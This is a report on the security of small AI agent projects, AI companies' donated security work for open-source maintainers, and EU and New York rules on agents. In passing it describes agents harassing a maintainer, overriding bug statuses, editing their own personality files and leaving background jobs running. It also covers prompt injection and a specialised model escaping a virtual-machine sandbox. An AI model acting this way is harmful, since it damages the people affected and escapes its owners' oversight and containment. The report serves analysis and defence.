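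The index includes very few small developers, if any. To qualify, an agent needed at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or a developer that was worth $1 billion or belonged to certain industry groups. Only seven of the 30 agents had an open-source harness, and all seven came from companies. OpenClaw, a few weeks old at the time, was not among them. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, used broader criteria and included some academic projects, but it also found little information on safety. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller agents may follow different patterns. A hobbyist may be more open than a large company about what can go wrong, but is unlikely to have test results to publish.

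### What a harness can still enforce

A small developer can still choose what the harness allows by default. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites assessments by OWASP, a software security organisation, which found that agents often start with exposed management ports and excessive privileges. A more cautious agent would obey only its owner's account until the owner adds someone else. It would also be unable to edit its own personality file. OpenClaw treats this editing as a feature, but an agent could instead suggest changes for the owner to make.

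Approval matters most for acts that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, spending money or publishing something about a named person. The harness should enforce approval in ordinary code and accept it only from the owner, which would have saved Ash's mail set-up. Some of the browser agents in the index ask before logins and payments, but a check limited to those steps would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's post. Williamson's message to the Fedora contributor is a good source of other steps to check. He wanted a person to review any change to a bug's status, and any confident claim or recommendation, before an agent posted it.

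The list has to stay short enough that owners still read each request, but most personal agents publish so rarely that a prompt each time is no great burden. OpenClaw has also added an option between approving everything and approving nothing, but it works only with OpenAI's models. The user runs Codex as the harness, and a component called Guardian then checks each action.

Limits on spending and activity are even easier to build. A low enough daily budget would have ended the hour-long conversation between the two agents sooner. The harness can also shut down background programs when the task that started them ends, unless the owner has agreed to keep them. A cap of, say, five public actions a day would have prevented most of the bug reassignments at Fedora, though it might not have kept the bad fix out of Anaconda.

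*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes logs as a way for teams to understand why an agent misbehaved and to investigate after an attack. Logs don't prevent either problem, but a dated history of MJ Rathbun's personality file would have shown when "Don't stand down" appeared, and possibly whether a person or the agent had added it. The agent must not be able to alter the log. Since the log will contain private emails, it should stay on the owner's computer and be deleted after a month or so.

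Every agent also needs an obvious way to stop it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop control for 20 of the 30 agents, and none for four that could run on their own. The control has to cancel scheduled jobs and background programs as well as the current task, because an agent like Ash could otherwise leave those jobs and programs running. Scheduled jobs could also expire every week unless the owner renews them. This would catch agents whose owners have forgotten them, but not an agent whose owner wants the experiment to continue.

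Finally, a harness can notify people that they are dealing with an agent. Of the 30 agents in the index, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing this by default, and six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. MJ Rathbun disclosed that it was an OpenClaw agent, but Shambaugh had no way to reach the person running it. A harness could add to every public post a label identifying the agent and a contact address that forwards messages to the owner without revealing their name.

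Anyone can delete such a label from open-source code, and people who don't want to hear complaints are the most likely to do so. To reach them, GitHub and similar sites would have to require the label and suspend agents without one. Shambaugh wants platforms to have duties of this kind, along with rules that make agents traceable to their operators and operators liable for what their agents do.

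## Patch the Planet: security work donated by AI companies

The agent in Fedora's bug tracker wore down a maintainer partly because arguing took none of its operator's time. Similarly, anyone can ask a language model to find a flaw in a program and get a detailed security report within minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to find out that the flaw isn't real.

Companies that sell AI models have begun to donate security help. OpenAI's programme, Patch the Planet, sends professional security engineers to open-source projects to find flaws, check them and help fix them.

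### Why curl stopped paying for reports

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data-transfer program, in the 1990s and still leads the project. Curl runs in phones, cars and televisions, but the project had only one full-time employee in early 2026. It used to run a bug bounty, paying people who reported real flaws. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that 30–70% of submissions were AI-written junk, though he found the exact share hard to assess. One report described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened, and included invented debugger output as evidence.

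Stenberg closed the bounty at the end of January to see whether people would stop sending guesses once there was no reward. He did not object to AI tools themselves, which had already helped curl fix more than 100 problems.

The junk reports did stop. By April, curl was confirming about 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before the junk arrived (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Ending the bounty may have helped, but better models were probably the main reason, since the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js noticed the same change, according to etn.se's *New problem*, and are unlikely to have all changed their rules at once. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg now objects to the word "slop" because the reports are usually accurate, though far too long.

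Accurate reports were harder on the team than false ones because, as at OpenClaw, real flaws take much longer to deal with. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, who normally works 50 hours a week on curl, was working more than that, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws published worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes, but the volunteers who write many of those fixes can't bring in help on that scale.

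### How Patch the Planet works

OpenAI launched the programme on 22 June 2026 with Trail of Bits, the security company that later audited OpenClaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the process, which has five steps:

1. Scoping. The engineers ask the maintainers what earlier reviews covered and what help they want. A project might prefer better release checks to more bug reports.
2. Search. OpenAI's models look for flaws, and the engineers direct them.
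3. Checking. An engineer reproduces each flaw, removes duplicates, compares it with the project's own account of what counts as a flaw, and corrects the severity.
4. Patches. The engineers write fixes and tests, and the maintainers decide whether to accept them.
5. Disclosure. The engineers report each flaw through the project's usual channel, and the maintainers decide how to publish it.

The models study published flaws and look for the same mistakes in other programs. They also feed identical input to two programs that should behave alike, and the engineers investigate any difference. In under a day, GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete system for testing zlib, a widely used compression library, with large amounts of malformed data. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* estimates that this would have taken one of the company's specialists two to three weeks.

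A tired maintainer probably values the checking most. Without guidance, the models rated everything as critical. People reporting flaws in OpenClaw also overused that label. The models did better when a project had written down what it trusts and what it considers serious. Trail of Bits found this "dramatically effective" with the documentation of a Python cryptography library. An agent developer can write a page like that in an evening, and it should also improve the reports that strangers' models produce.

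In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, opened 64 pull requests (proposed changes) and filed 51 public issues. By the time Trail of Bits published its account, maintainers had accepted 37 of the pull requests and fixed and closed 19 of the issues. The real total was higher because these figures leave out many flaws that were still private. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, took hours to write and merge fixes for all eight problems reported to them.

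By early November the programme covered 72 codebases. Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues, and maintainers had accepted 472 patches. Another 207 patches were waiting for a decision, and 1,376 issues had no patch yet.

### The PHP emergency

In October the programme helped with two much more dangerous flaws in PHP, the programming language that nearly 70% of websites run on. The flaws let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Calif, a security company working within Patch the Planet, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and the security company Wiz found both flaws independently. OpenAI says in its October update on *Patch the Planet* that it spent two months coordinating researchers and security companies while PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes.

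PHP released the fixes on 21 October. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that some government websites went offline that day and that attackers were already using the flaws. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had rules in place to block the attacks. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the feared wave of break-ins largely didn't happen.

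PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that they left it because every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. The few people who understood that part of PHP were also busy, so work on a fix kept stopping and starting. Constantin (2026) reported that the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays some of the developers, called this "a structural failure", in an article of that name. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contributors, according to *La fondation à but non lucratif qui s'occupe de PHP*.

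The audit had found the flaw but had not made users safer. Calif's working attack made the decision urgent, and outsiders then took on coordination that the maintainers had no time for. This is good evidence that a donor can do more than report more bugs. It is weaker evidence that PHP needed Patch the Planet in particular, since Wiz found the same flaws without it. The emergency effort did not solve PHP's staffing problem, and the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) appealed for support from the organisations that depend on PHP.

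### Glasswing and the GitHub fund

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April, mainly gives selected organisations free early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic thought was too good at finding flaws for general release. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security bodies.

In theory, maintainers could get access through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract and waited for weeks, then accepted when someone who already had access offered to run the scan for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's team agreed that one was a vulnerability, though a minor one. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

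Stenberg called the publicity around Mythos an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". But curl is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes to curl in under a year, so the result is weak evidence of what Mythos would find in a six-month-old agent.

Anthropic has since launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans projects automatically. In September an Anthropic researcher used it to find curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading a file to it.

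On 5 November the service emailed curl its next batch, 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg spread the reports over several days to spare his colleagues, and may leave the programme if later batches are as trivial.

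The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund instead gives each project about $10,000, and the project's maintainers take a three-week security course with maintainers from other projects.

| Programme | What a project gets | Who can get it | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet | A week of an engineer's time, patches, six months of ChatGPT Pro | Selected applicants, mainly widely used infrastructure | 2,055 issues reported and 472 patches accepted in 72 codebases |
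| Project Glasswing | Use of a restricted model | Selected organisations, and some open-source projects | At curl, one minor flaw from five claims |
| OSS Scanner | Automated reports, some with suggested patches | Critical open-source projects that sign up | At curl, one serious flaw, then five minor ones from 45 claims |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | About $10,000 and a course | Important or fast-growing projects | Over 1,100 flaws fixed in the first 71 projects |

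Nobody can rank the programmes on these numbers because GitHub counted flaws that its own scanner had detected, Trail of Bits counted issues that an engineer had checked, and curl is a single project. The comparison at curl suggests that an AI company should pay someone to sort its findings before sending them, since sorting 45 reports takes about as long whoever does it and the donor has the time.

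### What is left after the engineers leave

Maintainers who received help from Patch the Planet have praised it. One project had been through an audit the previous year and many AI scans, but the programme still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Its maintainer rated the reports as the best the project had received this year. Another maintainer wrote that all the findings were correct and that the patches "only needed minor tweaks".

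Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so a disappointed maintainer would not appear among them. Still, the maintainers specifically praised accurate severity, short explanations and an understanding of the project's security model, which maintainers complain are missing from other AI reports.

Some of the work, including new tests, should remain useful even if OpenAI is no longer involved. At python.org, the engineers installed zizmor, a free tool that checks GitHub build processes for the kind of weakness that exposed Cline. It runs whenever someone changes the code. One maintainer also said the project now understood much better what it would take to stay secure in the long term.

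The backlog of 1,376 issues without a patch is a worse legacy, averaging about 19 per codebase. Fixing 19 issues at an assumed two hours each would take a volunteer with five spare hours a week nearly two months, and some projects received far more than the average. Maintainers may write some of the fixes themselves, as aiohttp's did. But PHP's experience shows that a known flaw can wait a long time when the few people who could fix it are busy.

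Maintainers who accept a ready-made patch still have to look after that code for years. An AI-written fix can also change something it shouldn't, and Trail of Bits has published tools for detecting this. A developer who merges a patch without understanding it removes a known flaw but understands less of their own program.

The published totals count issues and patches, so they don't show whether the projects have become more capable. A better measure would be how quickly each project fixes a new flaw a year later without help, but Patch the Planet is too new for that. GitHub's fund focuses most directly on improving maintainers' skills, but much of the evidence for its effect is participants' own opinions of what they learned.

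An engineer who stays longer may do more to build a community's skills. A six-month Alpha-Omega grant pays for a security team at the PHP Foundation, led by Volker Dusch. The foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports that in his first month he spoke to 35 maintainers and shared hundreds of possible flaws, which led to nearly 100 public fixes. He also recruited volunteers to carry on the work. But he had little time left for the PHP language itself, where the October emergency arose.

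### Who gets chosen

Patch the Planet seeks projects that "the world depends on", according to its application form. The first participants included curl, Python and the Go programming language. These projects deserve the attention because a flaw in any of them can affect millions of people, but a solo developer's email agent is as unlikely to qualify under this rule as under Alpha-Omega's.

OpenAI could afford to include more small projects. If one engineer spent a week on each of the 72 codebases, the work would take about a year and a half. The true figure is higher, because Trail of Bits put dozens of engineers on the first week, but a public fund could pay for a program of this size.

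Developers who aren't selected can still use what the programme publishes. One of its reports matters to anyone who promises users a sandbox. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of virtual machine used to contain agents, and it escaped three times. In the last escape, it found and combined three previously unknown flaws by itself. An ordinary email agent is much less dangerous, because GPT-5.6-Cyber is a specialised hacking model and was told to escape. Even so, virtual machines need to be updated as promptly as containers.

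### When the donor has something to sell

OpenAI announced Patch the Planet and an update to Codex Security, its tool for finding flaws, on the same day, as part of a larger programme described in its *Daybreak* (2026). Projects in Patch the Planet get conditional access to Codex Security and six free months of ChatGPT Pro. Anthropic has also offered maintainers six free months of its Claude subscription, according to Nesbitt's *OSS Is Going Just Great*.

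OpenAI's wish for publicity is a poor reason to refuse a good patch, since a maintainer can test a patch whoever wrote it. The commercial motive probably matters more in deciding what companies give. Finding a 23-year-old flaw is excellent advertising for a model, but paying for a second salaried developer at curl would bring a company little publicity. Stenberg would prefer the developer. He wants companies that use curl to pay for more people to share the work, though he doesn't expect them to. He admits to envying projects whose terrible bugs brought them funding.

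Donors also control access to the strongest models. Stenberg was promised access to Mythos but never received it. Dusch found that some models refuse to help maintainers confirm a complex flaw, because confirming it means writing a working attack. A project that needs a company's permission to check reports could lose that ability when the company changes its safety rules, perhaps for good reasons.

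Independent agent developers have an extra reason to be careful, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents that compete with theirs. A list of unfixed flaws is sensitive even when the code is open source. Developers can use the scoping conversation to ask who will see the findings and for how long. There is no sign that OpenAI has misused any findings.

OpenClaw's audit is harder to judge, because OpenAI, which arranged it, also employs the project's founder. Trail of Bits would risk its reputation if it went easy on a project for OpenAI's sake, and the flaws it confirmed suggest that it didn't. But users can read only OpenClaw's summary. Publishing the full report would help, and so would having an unrelated organisation pay for the next audit.

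Any of these programmes could also end. OpenAI said Trail of Bits had committed its whole research team for the "initial surge". A project can prepare by running the donated tests on its ordinary build service and keeping the donated model out of its release process, so that the developer can still publish a fix if the subscription lapses.

### What curl did without a donor

A month-long break from vulnerability reports may have been the most effective relief for curl's maintainers in 2026. They accepted none in July, and Stenberg ignored the one that arrived by email. The team went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation, and he called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while".

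Customers with support contracts could still get help in July, which gave worried companies an obvious reason to buy one, but none did. Stenberg didn't know whether attackers had benefited from the pause, but thought it unlikely. The pause carried some risk, because the serious flaw reported in September may well have been in the code already.

Reports began pouring in again, and by October the main maintainers were once more close to their limit. Since 26 October curl has handled all but the most serious flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this lets attackers read about these flaws before the fixed version comes out. The team has also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, and rejects more reports about combinations of settings that nobody would use.

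An agent developer can copy the holiday and the stricter definition at no cost, as long as users know about both. Handling flaws in public is riskier for an agent, because a bug that looks minor may expose a user's mailbox. The developer should at least keep reports private when they involve passwords, the sandbox or the approval system.

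## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: duties for companies, foundations and individuals

curl's maintainers could stop accepting vulnerability reports for a month because no law required them to fix anything. Companies that sell software in the European Union will have less freedom from December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act begins to apply. The Act sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market, including products from abroad. Organisations that look after free software have a few light duties, and individuals who give software away usually have none.

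### What the Act covers, and when

The Cyber Resilience Act is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to another device or a network. An agent that someone installs on a laptop fits this definition. Manufacturers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

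On 27 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved about 80 pages of guidance on the Act. The guidance isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but national authorities will probably follow it. Formal adoption had to wait for translations into all the EU's languages, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide, *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

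Whether software counts as a product under the Act depends largely on where it runs. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that a downloaded app or a browser extension is a product, while a web application that people use only through a browser generally is not. If an installed program can't do its job without a server that its maker designed, the server is part of the product too.

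The Act usually doesn't cover the model behind an agent, because it leaves out cloud services that someone else designed and runs. When assessing the agent's risks, its maker would still have to consider what the model might do. Skills are harder to classify. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes source code as instructions in a programming language. A ClawHub skill written entirely in English doesn't match that description, although it can steal files as effectively as a program.

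### Three days to report an attack

Manufacturers must report any flaw in their product that attackers are already using, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, gives malicious code running on users' computers as an example of an incident, so a hijacked release like LiteLLM's would presumably count. The duty includes products that were on sale before September. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting lists three steps:

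1. Within 24 hours of learning about the problem, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of learning about it, the manufacturer sends a full notification.
3. The manufacturer then sends a final report. For a flaw, this is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the full notification.

If a company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has published a password-stealing version of its agent, it must send the warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Both go through a single website to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Fermigier, when the site opened, companies had to type each report by hand into about 20 fields and could not attach files. A two-person firm can manage this if one of them is reading messages that day.

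These deadlines would not have helped much with Cline. Adnan Khan's report on 1 January would not have triggered them, because it described a weakness that nobody was known to have exploited. The weakness was also in Cline's build system, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the guidance does not treat such internal systems as part of the product. Cline's reporting duty would probably have begun only with the hijacked release on 17 February. The reporting rules also set no deadline for the fix, since the 14 days for the final report start once a fix exists.

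Fines for breaking the Act's main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the consultancy noze. Small and very small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour warning deadline, but they still have to send the warning.

### What a manufacturer has to do

A manufacturer is a person or company that supplies a product under its own name as part of a commercial activity, so an individual selling an agent from home can be one.

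From December 2027, manufacturers must assess their product's security risks, document how they dealt with them, check that the product meets the Act's requirements and give it the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. They can do the check themselves unless the product belongs to a listed higher-risk category. They must also handle security flaws for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Five years is a daunting commitment for an agent's developer, given that OpenClaw was barely a year old in December 2026. Small firms get some relief because, under certain conditions, they can fix only the latest version if users can upgrade to it for free.

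Manufacturers also can't decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Orrick explains that under the guidance, they must judge risk by the Act's standard, whatever their budget or risk tolerance. If the available safeguards aren't enough, a manufacturer may have to change what the product does.

A company selling an agent could not leave prompt injection out of its risk assessment just by publishing a trust model that excludes most such attacks, as OpenClaw's does. The Act also requires a secure default configuration, so a paid agent that by default ran any command without approval and left its sandbox off would be hard to defend. If enforced, these requirements may do more for the safety of paid agents than the reporting rules.

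### Stewards and individuals

An open-source steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use and keeps the project viable. It can be an association, a foundation or a company, but not an individual.

Stewards must write and follow a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of security flaws (Springlex's copy of the law, *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, 2024). They must also cooperate with the authorities. Their reporting duties depend on how they support a project. Under the March draft, a foundation that only manages donations and events has no reporting duties. If it also runs the project's servers, it must report severe incidents that affect them and the software's security. If it supplies engineers, it must also report flaws that it knows attackers are exploiting.

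A steward can't be fined for failing in any of these duties, but it can't put the CE mark on the software, since it has not met a manufacturer's requirements. All these duties begin in December 2027, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026).

The Act doesn't cover individuals who publish free software without making money from it, or people who contribute code to a project that someone else controls. Whoever publishes the software and controls its development and releases is responsible for it. The draft adds that having permission to change the code isn't enough to make a person responsible.

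OpenSSF expects the steward rules to cover most of the open-source community. But heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that a working group on the Act found that most projects have no steward, because no company or foundation supports them. The working group is probably right about the number of projects, since so many have a single maintainer. OpenSSF may be thinking of the larger projects that its members use.

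### How money changes the answer

Charging for a program, or for some of its features, makes the seller a manufacturer. The guidance treats a free edition as a separate product, even if its code is almost the same as the paid edition's. The free edition stays outside the Act if the seller is an individual, but a company may have a steward's duties for it.

A free program can still be commercial if it exists to sell something else. The March draft gives the example of a free VPN app that lets users pay for extra servers. By the same reasoning, a developer who gives away an agent but sells model credits through it would probably be a manufacturer. That reasoning would not apply to a developer who tells users to buy their own access from Anthropic or OpenAI.

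An agent also counts as commercial if it requires personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. An agent that reports its version number so that its developer can warn users about flaws should not count as commercial for that reason, but one that requires users to share their activity for advertising would. The wording is awkward for email agents, which can't work without processing personal data. The draft's example is a fitness app that uses people's data for advertising or unrelated analysis, so a program that reads email on its owner's laptop and sends nothing to the developer is probably not the target.

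Accepting donations is less likely to count as commercial activity than the Act's text suggests. The Act's introduction lists donations above the cost of the software as a possible sign of commercial activity, but also says that accepting donations without intending to make a profit isn't commercial. Under the draft guidance, a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs, and those costs include the developer's reasonable living expenses.

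Donations count as a price if users have to pay them to get something essential. The draft treats a developer as a manufacturer in one example, where anyone can read the source code but only donors get ready-to-run versions and guaranteed security fixes. It is therefore safer for a small developer to thank donors with a badge or a mention and give the security fixes to everybody.

Charging for optional support, such as training or help with installation, doesn't count as selling the software, provided that anyone can download and use the program without that support. But a special edition that comes with technical support is a paid product, even if the same features are available for free elsewhere.

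### One email agent in five forms

The table shows how the Act would probably apply to the email agent from the earlier examples, the one that finds a plumber's invoice, if the project took each of five forms after December 2027.

| Form | Who has duties | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a donation link | Nobody | Nothing under the Act |
| Non-profit foundation | The foundation, as steward, if the agent is meant for commercial use | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting |
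| Company with free and paid editions | The company, as manufacturer of the paid edition and steward of the free one | Full duties for the paid edition, light ones for the free one |
| Hosted service, used only in a browser | Nobody, under this Act | Nothing under this Act, though data protection law still applies |
| Another firm's product with the agent built in | That firm, as manufacturer | Full duties for the whole product, including checks on the agent |

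If the hobbyist set up a one-person company to protect her savings and published the agent through it, she could lose the exemption because the company could become a steward. The company would then need a written security policy, but she would not face fines.

A foundation can earn money without becoming a manufacturer, as long as everything left after costs goes to its non-profit aims. It may have no duties at all, because a foundation is a steward only if it supports software meant for commercial use. If only households use the email agent, its foundation could argue that the agent isn't meant for commercial use, but that argument fails if manufacturers regularly contribute code or money because they build on the agent. The OpenClaw Foundation is very likely a steward, because engineers from Red Hat and NVIDIA work on its code.

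The company with a free and a paid edition has the most work. For the paid edition, it needs the risk assessment, the documents, the CE mark, years of support and someone to meet the 24-hour deadline. Users of the free edition should get many of the same fixes, since the two editions share most of their code.

The hosted service holds the mail credentials of all its users in one place, so a single break-in could expose everyone, yet the Act places no duties on its operator. NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security, applies to cloud services, but generally only to medium-sized and larger companies, so a three-person start-up falls outside both laws. If the start-up releases a phone app for the service, though, the app is a product under the Act, and any server the company designed to make the app work is part of that product.

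When another firm builds the agent into its accounting software, the hobbyist still has no duties. That holds even if the firm pays her to add a feature, as long as she publishes the result for everyone. The firm has to check the agent before using it and handle any flaws in it afterwards. It must report a flaw in the agent to the authorities only if attackers have used that flaw against the accounting software itself.

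None of these duties pays a user whose money or files are gone. The EU's Product Liability Directive deals with compensation.

### Duties that follow income, not risk

The Act's duties depend on whether a developer makes money from the software, although the danger from an agent depends more on how many people use it and what it can reach. OpenClaw was probably at its most dangerous in January 2026, when one person was giving it away, thousands of new users were arriving and a single link could give an attacker full control of the agent. Assuming Steinberger wasn't making money from the program, he would have had no duty under the Act to fix that flaw or tell anyone about it, even if the Act had been fully in force. The duties would have first applied months later, to a foundation with staff and sponsors.

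Imposing full duties on hobbyists would not close this gap. Steinberger fixed the flaw without being legally required to, but he lacked time and expert reviewers. If required to provide five years of support, many people in his position would stop publishing or, worse, publish anonymously.

A smaller duty might be worth having. Once a free AI agent passed, say, 100,000 users, its developer could be required to name someone who reads security reports and to say publicly if nobody is reading them. Counting the users would be difficult, as it is for OpenClaw.

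### Two languages, two kinds of steward

The company with two editions also can't be the manufacturer of one and the steward of the other, on either of two readings of the CRA. The English text defines a steward as "a legal person, other than a manufacturer". *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, by OSADL, an association for open source in industry, takes this to mean that a manufacturer can't also be a steward. Fermigier points out that the French text refers to "the" manufacturer, which seems to mean the manufacturer of the same product. On that reading, a company could sell one program and be the steward of another, but not if the two are editions of the same program.

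All 24 language versions have equal legal force. The July guidance goes further than either text and allows a company to be both, even for two editions of the same program. Fermigier welcomes this but notes that it depends on guidance the Commission can revise.

The strict English reading might help the company. If it can't be a steward, and its free edition isn't on the market in the legal sense, then nobody has duties for the free edition. A court might well reject that outcome, so until one rules, it is sensible for the company to write the security policy anyway. The policy takes little work, and the company already needs most of it for the paid edition.

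Businesses that help with other people's projects worry about being classed as stewards. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked the Commission to make clear that incidental support alone doesn't make a company a steward, but the final guidance didn't do so. The definition requires a steward to keep the project viable, so lending an agent project one engineer for a week shouldn't make a company one. A cautious legal department might still refuse to allow it, though, and small projects can't easily do without that kind of help.

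### Standards that weren't ready

The Act describes its security requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. A manufacturer that follows an officially listed standard can presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. By mid-September 2026, when reporting had already begun, the EU had not listed any such standards.

The Commission has asked for around 41 standards. In July it proposed moving the deadline for the two most general ones, on secure development and on handling flaws, to 31 October 2026. Standards for particular types of product were due by the end of December, and the rest by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full. Large manufacturers can pay consultants to guess what the standards will require, but a two-person company selling an agent would do better to wait for the general standards and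 meanwhile work on measures that any standard is likely to include, such as safe defaults and prompt fixes.

In September there was also still no system for issuing security attestations for free software. These would be voluntary certificates showing that a project meets certain requirements. The Act allows users, public bodies or manufacturers to request and pay for one, so a hobbyist wouldn't have to. Attestations might be the most useful part of the law for a small agent, because they could turn a company's private checks into evidence that everyone can read.

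*Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a June warning from OpenSSF that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act's deadline and unprepared for it. This may not matter much for an unpaid individual, but it matters more for someone who has started selling a paid edition and doesn't realise that this makes them a manufacturer.

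### Will companies pay for what they use?

Defenders of the exemption for individuals can reply that the Act makes companies responsible for the free software in their products, so companies should end up giving money and fixes to the people who write it. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component must tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and, where appropriate, share the fix. The Eclipse Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, also believes the Act encourages manufacturers to work more closely with projects.

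The best argument for giving fixes to the original project is that it would cost much less than maintaining them privately. A company that fixes a component only in its own copy has to repeat the work whenever the original changes. OpenSSF's *CRA Deadlines & the True Cost of Open Source Compliance* (2026), an interview with Dave Russo of Red Hat, puts the cost of maintaining private copies at $250,000 per release.

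But that incentive existed before the Act, and many companies ignored it. The figure also measures what companies could save, not what maintainers receive. There is no evidence yet that the Act has brought maintainers more money, and it would be early to expect any, since the duties to check components and share fixes don't apply until December 2027. Fermigier lists who pays maintainers among the problems the Act leaves open.

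Maintainers are more likely to receive fixes than money, because the Act requires companies to share fixes but not to fund anyone. But they may first notice an increase in reports. If 50 companies build the same email agent into their products and run the same scanner, they could all report the same flaw. The guidance limits these duplicates a little by not requiring a company to report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it. Companies should also use the project's own reporting channel if it has one. Developers can therefore save time by publishing a security contact and quickly acknowledging known flaws, in public if that is safe.

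The required checks on components might not catch a serious attack either. The Act suggests looking for regular security updates, searching public databases for known flaws and, where necessary, running extra tests. In March 2024, xz would have passed the first two checks because an active maintainer published regular updates and nobody had yet reported the backdoor. Only a test like Malka's comparison of two builds would have had a good chance of finding it.

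### The AI Act and New York's RAISE Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is about security, so it would not have applied to MJ Rathbun's attack on a volunteer, or to an agent that deletes its owner's photographs by mistake. Most small agent developers are also largely outside the laws written specifically for AI.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for banned uses, high-risk uses and systems that have to disclose that they are AI. An agent that sorts a household's email is not normally high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants generally is, even if a hobbyist wrote it and gave it away. The disclosure rule could also apply to a free agent that writes to strangers. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on the companies that train them, not on people who connect a harness to somebody else's model.

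New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $500 million in annual revenue. The hobbyist with a donation link will not reach that threshold, but the company that supplies her agent's model may well have.

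## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays for harm

In the European Union, people can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its manufacturer was careless. From 9 December 2026, the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software, including AI agents, counts as a product.

Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive lets a user who has lost files sue for compensation. It also covers software wherever it runs, including an email agent that people use only through a browser.

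Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Product Liability Directive matters more than the AI Act to one-person businesses and small firms that make software. He has worked in communications since 1989, builds his own tools with Claude Code and is about to test his first app with other users.

### Which losses count

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. Only individuals can claim, not companies. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, so small claims are possible. Countries can't cap what a manufacturer owes.

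The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, which leaves out much of the harm an agent can do to its owner. The introduction to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final draft of the law, explains these limits.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovering them, but probably nothing if she has a backup |
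| Deletes a freelancer's invoices | No, because she uses them for work |
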